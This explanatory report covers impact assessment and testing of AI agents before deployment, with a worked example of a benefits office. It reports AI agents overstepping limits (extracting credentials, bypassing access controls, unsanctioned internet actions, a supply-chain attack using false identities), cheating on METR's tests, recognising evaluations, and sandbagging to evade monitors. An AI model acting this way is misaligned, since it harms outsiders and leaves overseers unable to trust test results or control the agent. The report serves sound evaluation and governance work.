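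The code is close to what an agent's impact assessment needs, because it treats tools as part of what is tested and explicitly makes a new tool a reason to reassess. But it addresses large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and a wrong income in one family's record is far below that scale. Its duties also fall on the model's developer, which may not know that the housing office has connected a database. An office could borrow the code's method, but it could not expect the developer's report to cover the office's own tools.

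### What guidance for agents adds

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. This made Singapore the first country with a governance framework specifically for agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). The framework is for organisations that build their own agents and for those that buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

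IMDA's framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The first matters most for impact assessment. IMDA says that an agent's risk depends on factors such as the scope of its actions, whether they are reversible, and how autonomous the agent is. The housing office could record these factors for each tool.

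| Tool | Scope of action | Reversible? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' records | Edit contact details, but not income | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | The agent acts alone |
| Email | Write to applicants only | No | An officer approves refusals |
| Viewing calendar | Book and cancel | Yes, until somebody else takes the slot | The agent acts alone |

None of the six elements of the FRIA requires such a table. Canada's questionnaire and the Catalan template cover whether people can recover from a harm, which is different from whether staff can undo an action. An officer can reopen a wrongly closed application in a minute, but the family may already have lost the flat. An assessment of an agent therefore needs to cover both.

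IMDA also recommends setting limits at the outset. Nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might take, but an office can prevent any sequence that needs the tool for deleting records by withholding that tool. Such a limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, as Anthropic found when its models reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. Limits also leave more work to staff, who have to edit incomes themselves if the agent cannot. IMDA's three factors help an office see this trade-off but do not specify how much risk to accept.

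A broader set of principles followed in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed. A companion report names ten principles for managing the risks of agents:

- in design: least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), traceable identity and auditability;
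- in testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability;
- in operation: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

Validated deployment is the most relevant principle for an assessment before launch because it makes testing part of the decision to deploy, whereas a deployer can complete a FRIA without running any test. Resilience to attack and stability among several agents are separate principles, so an assessor who adopted the list would have to address planted instructions and other people's agents, which are easy to miss under the older headings.

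Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence and practices behind the principles vary in maturity. Work on multi-agent systems and on the supply chains behind agents is still largely research. They also list better benchmarks as a research priority, because there is a gap between agents' apparent reliability in evaluations and their reliability in use. Requiring validation before an agent is deployed is therefore sensible, but in some areas an office could not yet find a good existing test.

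The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The office warns that organisations may define the purpose of an agent's data processing too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal data than they need. The report is not formal guidance, but both concerns fit into a DPIA, which must already explain why the processing is necessary. The housing office could explain this separately for each tool. For example, to arrange a viewing, the agent may need a family's phone number but is unlikely to need their medical notes.

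The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. It sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Covering technology providers matters because a bank that uses an agent may depend on one for the model, the tools and the test results. Deployers that carry out a FRIA under EU law similarly rely on the provider for facts.

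### Do agents need requirements of their own?

The first argument for technology-neutral rules is that "agent" is hard to define. The European Commission notes in its answers on the AI Act that people use the word for different kinds of things. Suppliers could also design products to fall just outside any legal definition. Most of the corporate products that Ali and colleagues studied combined fixed workflows with agentic steps, so many would be borderline cases.

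Neutral rules also go out of date more slowly. The FCA's *Mills Review* of the future of AI in retail financial services notes that more than 20 frontier models appeared during the review. It recognises that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but says regulators should not "rush to write rules". A rule about browser tools written in 2025 might already be out of date, whereas a duty to treat customers fairly applies whichever tool an agent uses.

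The FCA started from neutral rules but found a specific question about agents that they didn't answer. In December 2025, an FCA official said that existing rules would apply to agents, including the rules that hold senior managers responsible and put customers' interests first (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). In March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether payment rules needed to change. Payment Expert (2026) explains that nobody had settled how consent and liability work when an agent starts a payment for a customer. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Mills Review later recommended an "agentic supervisory model", which would materially change how the FCA regulates AI.

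Supporters of separate requirements argue that such gaps are common because the main rules are older than the products. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* says that Singapore's 2020 and 2024 guidance did not anticipate AI that acts. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the AI auditing company Eticas, match 70 kinds of AI risk with 18 external frameworks in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. Agentic AI is one of their ten top-level categories, and they see a structural gap because the major regulations predate agents as a way of deploying AI.

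A rule's age alone is weak evidence of a gap. Article 14 of the AI Act predates most of today's agents but covers stopping them quite well. Eticas also sells the kind of audit that its taxonomy supports, and it keeps most of its test methods private.

Its one fully published example is more persuasive, though it concerns a chat model. Seven frameworks mention leaks of personal data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite published test results for an early version of GPT-4 that had people's email addresses in the text it was given. The model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when it saw no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. The model is too old for these figures to apply to current agents, but they show that an assessor could write "tested for leaks, none found" under the right heading and miss a serious problem, because the result depends so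 heavily on what the model has just read. An agent that reads emails from strangers encounters far more varied text than the model did in these tests.

Supporters of neutral rules are right that the law already applies to agents, and that a separate agent law would lead to arguments about definitions. But a law can apply to agents without requiring assessors to record an agent's permissions, which of its actions can be reversed, or which systems it can reach. These details distinguish a fairly safe agent from a dangerous one with the same model. Neutral law can accommodate them if regulators add them to templates and guidance, much as IMDA has done without new legislation.

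The rules on purpose are harder to fix with templates, which cannot settle who is responsible when an agent enters a high-risk area that both its provider and its deployer had excluded. That would require an authoritative interpretation of Article 25 or an amendment to it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article, and Schnurr wants them to set out how responsibility is divided between an agent's provider and the organisation in whose systems the agent acts.

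The EU could more easily change what the assessment must contain, because the FRIA template is still a draft. Its question about specific risks could require a list of the agent's tools, what each can change and which changes staff can undo. Public bodies would then have to provide this list whenever an agent requires a FRIA, but most private employers would not, because they do not have to complete one.

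## What can tests show about an agent before it is deployed?

A list of an agent's tools and permissions shows what it could do, but testers have to run it on realistic cases and check what happened to find out what it does with them. The result depends heavily on which version they ran, how many times they ran it and what they counted as a failure.

### Testing the whole system

An agent's abilities depend on its scaffold and tools, so tests need to cover the whole system that the housing office will use, including its instructions, permissions and time limits.

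*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some of these settings matter. The researchers gave an agent four scientific tasks, such as predicting how strands of RNA fold. Each task already had a published specialist model, but the agent had to write the code to run it. They varied five settings: how much information the agent received, whether it wrote out its reasoning, how firmly the instructions told it to check its answer, how long it could run, and how large its language model was. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

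Repeating a run with the same combination of settings often gave a different score. With runs that barely beat a trivial answer excluded, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs and 46% from changing the settings. A single run is therefore poor evidence of what the same agent will do next time.

Of the five settings, the information given to the agent had the largest effect, ahead of the size of the model. So a supplier's test with detailed instructions is weak evidence of how well the same model will work from a housing officer's short note. However, when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect.

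One task shows especially well why testing an agent's language model is not enough. The agent had to answer astronomy questions, and its language model could answer about 97% of them correctly without help. The agent could also use a specialist model, which answered only 67% correctly. It still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and its average score was 69%.

The experiment covered only four tasks from two sciences. It did not vary memory or permissions, although the difference between reading and editing records shows that permissions matter too.

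### What to measure

Testers can start by measuring task success, but they can define it too loosely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. After each run, their software compared the databases with the state the task required. A run failed if any change was missing, wrong or unrequested, so an agent that paid the right refund but also altered another customer's record got no credit. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so a tester who read only the agent's last message could have mistaken them for successes.

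The researchers ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models. These are three of the results:

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have completed a given task 20 times in a row with a probability of 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. It actually did so on 47.5% of tasks, which means it was dependable on almost half of them and completed the rest only sometimes or never. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a vendor who showed only its best runs could make nearly any task look solved.

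Tests had already shown a gap between single and repeated success in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1*, τ-bench, a benchmark from that year, introduced the measure of whether an agent succeeds in every run. On its retail tasks, the older model GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks.

An application normally goes through the housing agent once, so the average success rate determines how many families suffer an error. Success in every run matters for fairness, because two families with identical papers should get the same treatment. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. The office could sort its own tasks this way and give the agent only those it solves consistently.

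Testers also need to count actions outside the agent's authority, even in runs that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on the company's own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. Astra had fewer flags overall but searched for credentials more often than Sol, so a report should break the count down by type.

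An agent can also do harm while reaching a correct result. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team. The housing agent could find a mother's correct income by emailing her employer, who would then learn that she had applied for social housing. The run would pass a check of the database alone, because the income in her record would be right. To detect the disclosure, somebody has to read the trajectory, or at least the outgoing messages.

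The basic test of how an agent handles hostile text measures how often it resists instructions planted in what it reads. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, a large improvement from 96.23%. But if each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both Astra's training and this test, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might work better.

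Finally, the agent should hand a case to a person when it cannot or should not decide it. Testers need to count both missed and unnecessary handovers, because an agent could avoid missing any by passing every case to an officer, which would make it useless. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests a similar decision, whether to proceed with an analysis, divert it or stop. Where the right decision was to divert, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on about 11% of tasks. Diverting an analysis is not quite the same as calling an officer, but these results are a good reason to test handover separately.

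### How much do clean runs prove?

The bound of about 3/*n* for an error-free test of the ranking software also applies when an agent never oversteps its authority in *n* runs, so 100 clean runs still leave room for a failure rate of 3%. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

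(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is too high for very small tests, so the table uses the exact formula. The table's last column applies the bound to an agent that handles 10,000 applications a year.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
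| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot establish that. Researchers commonly run each case five times. Wiedmann and colleagues did so, as did *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Five runs can show that an agent is erratic, but they are far too few to show that a serious failure is rare. If the office sees one failure, the upper bound rises from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

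The choice of cases determines what the bound covers. If the office tests 100 different applications chosen at random, the bound applies to applications of that kind in general, but 100 runs of one application support a bound only for that application. If the office finds a failure, rewrites the agent's instructions and repeats the same 100 cases, a second round without failures is weaker evidence, because the office has fitted the new instructions to those cases.

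### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Test runs can also influence one another, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

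In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
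| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, is therefore misleading for any particular model. The usual formulas for failure rates assume independent runs, so they do not apply even to the 21% for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, later agents found its instructions and reused its accounts, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

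The conditions also differed from those of a public product. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the challenge within its permitted scope, although agents also exceeded their scope in runs with correct instructions. The incident is good evidence that an agent with a hard goal can try to deceive outsiders without anyone asking it to, but not of how often the housing agent would do so.

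The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the runs as they happened.

### One model, three scores

The rules for scoring a test can change the result as much as the agent does. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

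The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon three ways, changing only how it scored these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
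| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

For an impact assessment, the cheating may matter more than the time horizon. An agent that passes a test by extracting the answer might also clear a backlog by closing applications without processing them. METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so a test that uses the supplier's prompt may not predict how the agent will behave with the office's prompt. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so the problem is not limited to METR's tasks.

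### What evaluations usually leave out

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, and recorded which kinds of measure each paper included.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
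| Safety and governance | Robustness, compliance, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, usability, fit with people's work | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, return on investment | 30% |
| Any measure over time | Changes in performance after months of use | 5% |

The safety figure probably overstates how many papers measured what an assessor needs, because a paper that measured only explainability would count. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers. Both figures are higher than the 83% they report overall, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. The review also does not cover tests that companies keep private, or anything published since April 2025.

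The pattern is still plausible, since software can score task success automatically, while measuring trust requires people, and measuring change takes months. The omissions matter a good deal for the housing office, because a one-afternoon test cannot show whether officers will stop reading the agent's drafts by spring, or what the agent will do with notes saved from hundreds of earlier cases. The review also cites a study of medical triage systems that did well in the laboratory but made little or no difference in clinics.

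### When the test differs from real use

A simulation lets an agent make mistakes without hurting anyone, but it leaves out some of the difficulties of real use. The simulated customers built by Li and colleagues cooperate, keep the same goal and answer the agent's questions. Real applicants sometimes change their minds, send the wrong document or stop replying. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to move from fixed benchmarks to tests that reflect actual use, including randomised trials over longer periods. These tests would give better evidence, but a trial on real applicants would expose some of them to the agent's mistakes.

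Different simulations can suggest opposite conclusions about the same model, so an assessor who reads only one may get a one-sided view. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulations, it carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because an agent can behave better in routine work and worse when a tempting shortcut is available.

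Testers often switch safeguards off to see what the model itself would do. OpenAI tested harmful requests without its products' system-level safeguards, and Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without cyber safeguards. Such results may overstate the danger of the finished product, but they are useful if a safeguard might fail. The office needs results for the agent as the office will run it, and ideally a second set with each important safeguard off.

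A limit on computing time can make an agent look less capable than it is. AISI found that raising the limit changed the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. If the supplier tested the housing agent for ten minutes per case and the office lets it run all night, the agent may find solutions and shortcuts that it didn't find in testing.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment to see what it could learn. Despite countermeasures, OpenClaw identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. This does not show that Astra tends to do so without that pressure.

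An agent that recognizes a test can appear safer or riskier than it is. It might follow the rules more carefully than it would at work, or it might take risks because the targets seem fictional. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Clean results could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehavior. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, because OpenAI could detect it. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide their problems. Taken too far, this reasoning would make every good result suspicious. METR says outsiders need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which explanation is right, and a housing office will never have that access.

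The problem should affect results on accuracy less than results on conduct, because recognising a test does not help an agent read a blurred payslip. To test conduct, the office can give the agent realistic old cases in a copy of the office's own systems, without telling it that this is a test.

### What a test report must disclose

An assessor can use a test result only if its conditions are clear enough to compare with the planned use. The report should therefore disclose:

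- the exact versions of the model and scaffold, with the instructions, tools, permissions and memory that the agent had;
- which safeguards were on, and whether anyone verified what the agent could reach, including the internet;
- where the tasks came from, how they differ from real use, and whether the developer trained the agent on similar ones;
- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and the limits on time or computing;
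- how many runs never finished, because an average of finished runs can flatter an agent;
- the average success rate, the share of tasks completed in every run, and the uncertainty of both;
- every type of unauthorised or harmful action, with the number of runs in which it occurred, even if the final result was correct;
- the definition of cheating, and how the results change under a different scoring rule;
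- who or what checked the trajectories, and how reliably that check finds known problems;
- any signs that the agent recognised the test;
- who did the testing, who paid for it and who could block publication.

The last item matters even with a respected tester. METR could not publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers can decide how much weight to give the evaluation.

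Unfinished runs are easy to overlook. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, the agent completed 95% of runs on the astronomy questions but only 62% on RNA folding. Giving the agent more time sometimes raised the completion rate but lowered the average score of finished runs. In such cases, a supplier could make either more time or less time look better by reporting only one of these figures.

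Suppliers may have good reasons to withhold trajectories, which can contain customer data or attack methods, but they can still disclose the settings, counts and scoring rules. If a supplier refuses to disclose even these, the office should treat the success rate it reports as unsupported and run its own test before giving the agent access to live records.

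## What would an assessment of one agent contain, and when would it have to be redone?

There are plenty of headings to choose from when assessing an agent, but no agreed form for the evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of work on validating agents, finds that governance documents are fairly clear that traceability, change control and evidence from use are expected. They are far less specific about how to present trajectories, records of people overruling the agent, and triggers for new tests so that a reviewer can check them.

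The example below fills in such a record for a fictional benefits office, using fictional figures. The office pays a monthly supplement to families on low incomes. Each year, 10,000 families who are entitled to the supplement apply, along with others who are not. The office's agent reads each application, looks up incomes in the tax authority's register, writes to applicants for missing papers and drafts a decision. An official then signs or rejects the draft.

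### Purpose and tools

The purpose entry reads "prepare applications for the supplement so that an official can decide them". The forbidden uses are investigating fraud, closing applications, contacting employers or landlords, and working on any other benefit. For each one, the office notes whether software blocks it or the agent is only instructed not to do it. The agent has no tool for closing an application, but it could use its existing permissions to compare incomes and look for fraud. Only an instruction prohibits this, so the office has to test whether the agent follows it.

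| Tool | What the agent can do | What the software blocks | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application files | Read forms and attachments | Editing or closing an application | Nothing to undo |
| Income register | Look up members of the applicant's household | Looking up anyone else | No, since the agent has already read the data |
| Letters | Ask the applicant for missing papers in standard wording | Free text, and letters to anyone else | No, though staff can send a correction |
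| Draft decisions | Write a draft and its reasons | Signing or sending the decision | Yes, until an official signs |

The record also identifies the exact version of the model, the agent's instructions and the settings of each tool. The agent keeps no notes from one application to the next.

### Who is affected

The list of those affected starts with applicants and their families, including families who give up after a confusing letter. Former partners are easier to miss because they have not applied for anything, but the register holds their incomes and an old form may contain their names. The officials are affected because they will mostly check drafts instead of writing decisions. The list also includes the tax authority, whose register the agent could overload or search without permission.

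The office showed its plans to an association of claimants. The association objected that the standard letter gave people ten days to reply, which is too short for someone who needs a document from abroad, and the office extended the deadline to thirty days. Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template*, written for deployers of agents, has a useful table for recording such consultations, with columns for what each group said and what the deployer did about it.

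### What the tests found

The office tested the whole agent in a copy of its own systems:

- On 600 past applications from eligible families, with one run each, the agent drafted 12 wrongful refusals (2%).
- On 50 applications, with 20 runs each, it reached the same outcome every time for 44 of them.
- On 300 different letters containing planted instructions, it obeyed none, which still leaves room for a failure rate of about 1%.
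- In 4 of the 600 runs on past applications, it looked up an applicant's former partner. The office's programmers then restricted the register tool to members of the household.

The 12 wrongful refusals were not evenly spread. Six came from the 60 self-employed applicants (10%) and six from the other 540 (1.1%).

The office then tested its officials by mixing 60 wrongful refusals into their ordinary files over four weeks, at the normal workload. They caught 42 (70%): 34 of the 40 concerning employees but only 8 of the 20 concerning self-employed people. The register shows last year's income for the self-employed, and both the agent and the officials relied on it.

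The office can now estimate how many eligible families would receive a wrongful refusal each year, given that 1,000 of the 10,000 are self-employed:

self-employed: 1,000 × 10% × 60% missed = 60

everyone else: 9,000 × 1.1% × 15% missed ≈ 15

That makes 75 missed errors a year. Multiplying by the two average rates (10,000 × 2% × 30%) would give only 60, which is too low because the officials miss errors most often in the group where the agent makes them most often.

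The result holds only for officials with the same workload as in the trial, when each checked 40 drafts a day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for reviewers and monitoring how long they spend on each case, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agent down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The office therefore makes a limit of 40 drafts a day per official a condition of its approval.

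### Ratings, residual risk and approval

The office rates each right separately, on the four levels from low to very high, and puts the evidence beside the rating.

| Right | Possible harm | Evidence | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | An eligible family receives a refusal | 12 wrong drafts in 600; officials caught 42 of 60 planted errors | Very high | Medium, if officials handle self-employed applicants without the agent |
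| Data protection | The agent reads an outsider's income | 4 cases in 600 runs | High | Low, because the tool now rejects such searches |
| Effective remedy | A refusal gives the wrong reason, so the family appeals on the wrong grounds | Wrong reasons in 21 of 600 drafts | High | Medium; officials must write the reasons for refusals themselves |
| Non-discrimination | Families with foreign documents wait longer | Only 17 such families in the test | High | High until the office has tested more cases |

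In the last row, the office leaves the rating high because it doesn't know how large the harm is. Canada's questionnaire would instead give an unknown risk the lowest score.

Microsoft's template also goes through the rights one by one, and its overall rating includes reversibility. But its list of eight areas omits social assistance, the right a benefits office exists to serve. The providers and deployers interviewed by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights made a similar omission. The template has boxes for whether somebody tested for bias, but none for the number of runs or the result.

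The office decides that the agent will not draft decisions for self-employed applicants, so the expected number of wrongful refusals involving the agent falls to about 15 a year. Both of the rates behind that figure rest on only six errors, so the true number could easily be two or three times as high. For comparison, the office rechecked 500 applications from eligible employees from before it had the agent and found that officials had wrongly refused two. At that rate, officials would wrongly refuse 36 of the same 9,000 families a year, though two errors are also weak evidence.

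Three people sign the record: the data protection officer, a lawyer, and an outside reviewer who reran 50 of the tests. The director of benefits accepts the residual risk in her own name. Her approval expires after one year, or sooner if one of the listed changes occurs.

### Three changes

Six months later, the office gives the agent a tool that pays the supplement as soon as an official signs. Then the supplier updates the model. Finally, a public employment agency's agent starts sending the office's agent news about people who have found or lost jobs.

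| Change | Reassessment triggers | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | The ISO/IEC list (complexity); Canada's rule (functionality); the EU duty to update, if the office considers the risks changed; possibly a substantial modification | Table of tools, harm ratings, test with planted instructions, trial of the officials for approvals | List of affected people; accuracy of drafts, if a smaller test confirms it |
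| Model update | The ISO/IEC list (performance); Canada's rule, if the model's capabilities grow; no direct mention among the FRIA's elements | Every result from running the agent | Permissions, blocks in the software, list of affected people |
| Second agency's agent | The ISO/IEC list (environment, interested parties); nothing clear in Canada's rule; the EU duty, if the office considers that an element has changed | List of affected people, test with planted instructions, any result that depends on who writes to the agent | Accuracy on applications that the other agent has not touched |

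The payment tool adds a harm that the first assessment had no reason to cover. A wrong approval used to go to the payments department first, where somebody might notice it. Now the agent sends the money at once, and a family that has spent an overpayment may end up in debt to the office. Attackers also have more to gain. All 300 planted instructions failed, but none tried to change a bank account. The trial tested the officials only on wrongful refusals, so it doesn't show that they would notice a wrongful approval.

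The office does not have to repeat everything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, suggests targeted tests for minor changes and possibly re-evaluating the whole system when its physical authority or exposure to hazards changes. The power to make payments is a reasonable equivalent of physical authority. If the tool can pay only the amount on the signed decision, into an account that staff have verified, the office has much less to test.

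After the model update, the office would have to rerun the tests with the 600 applications, the 50 repeated cases and the 300 planted instructions, even though the agent's tools and instructions stay the same. It would also have to run at least a small trial with officials, in case the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much an organisation's old logs still prove after it changes an agent. They gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged runs, and it reproduced none of them, although the old model reproduced them all. The old runs no longer described the agent, though this does not show that the new model was worse.

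A supplier may also update the model without telling anyone. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends giving each approved version of an agent's instructions a digital fingerprint and suspending the agent when the instructions in use do not match. This detects changes to the office's instructions but not to a model the supplier hosts. The office therefore needs a contract that guarantees notice of model updates and lets it stay on the old version until the tests are finished. It could also run the same twenty applications every morning and look for unusual differences in the results.

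Nobody at the office has changed anything when the employment agency's agent starts writing to it. An official might notice only that some letters now arrive at three in the morning. The office cannot inspect the other agent or copy it into a test system. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment. Where that is impossible, they recommend tests against imitations of the other agent, which they consider less valid.

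Zhao and colleagues found that the result of such a test depends a good deal on its starting point. They had one agent work on a computer for up to seven steps and a second agent continue from there. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when tested on a clean computer, 11.5% in the real relay, and about 12% when tested from a saved copy of the first agent's work. The clean test overstated the harm here, but it could understate it in another system. The two agents also both broke the rules in the same relay four times as often as their separate rates would predict if their failures were independent. The office should therefore test its agent on real messages from the agency's agent, including wrong ones.

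Until then, it can send the agency's messages to an official. A longer-term solution is a fixed form with fields for the person's identity number, the employer and the start date. If a field is empty, the agent has to ask for the missing information, whereas with free text it might guess.

### Narrowing what the agent can do

Giving the agent fewer abilities is the easiest way to keep an assessment valid. For example, the block on searching for people outside the household works just as well after a model update, because it does not depend on the model.

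Old tests also remain more useful after a restriction than after most other changes. Zhao and colleagues replay each logged run up to the first step that the new rule would have changed. If there is no such step, the old result stands, provided that nothing else has changed and the agent does not behave differently because it knows about the rule. In the office's test, the restriction on the register tool would have changed 4 of the 600 runs, so the office had to repeat only those four.

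The condition about what the agent knows is important. When Zhao and colleagues announced a new restriction in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than predicted from the old logs. An agent normally receives a description of each of its tools, so a new tool, such as the payment tool, could affect its behaviour even in runs that don't use it.

Reid and colleagues observe that organisations usually get agents approved by restricting them until they fit a traditional risk assessment, which leaves the agents with a smaller range of mostly procedural tasks. At the benefits office, this means officials must handle 1,000 self-employed applications a year themselves, and these are probably the ones that take longest.

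### Releasing the agent in stages

The office could instead give the agent more freedom as results come in. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends human approval for sensitive actions until security measurements reach their targets. The office might first have the agent draft decisions for self-employed applicants without using them, then show the drafts to officials, and finally let the agent write to these applicants. The office would set the threshold for each stage in advance, because a manager with a backlog will be tempted to accept whatever the last result was.

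Collecting enough cases takes time, especially for small groups. With 1,000 self-employed applicants a year, the office would need seven months to collect the 600 error-free cases that support a limit of 1 in 200, and a model update in the sixth month would restart the count.

### Approving changes in advance

Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a medical device manufacturer can submit a plan with its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

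Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the developers had to check that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%, had such plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

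The benefits office could write a similar plan for model updates. A new version from the same supplier, with the same tools, could go live if it did at least as well on the original tests in every group. The office would still have to run the tests, but it would already have decided which tests to run and what result is good enough.

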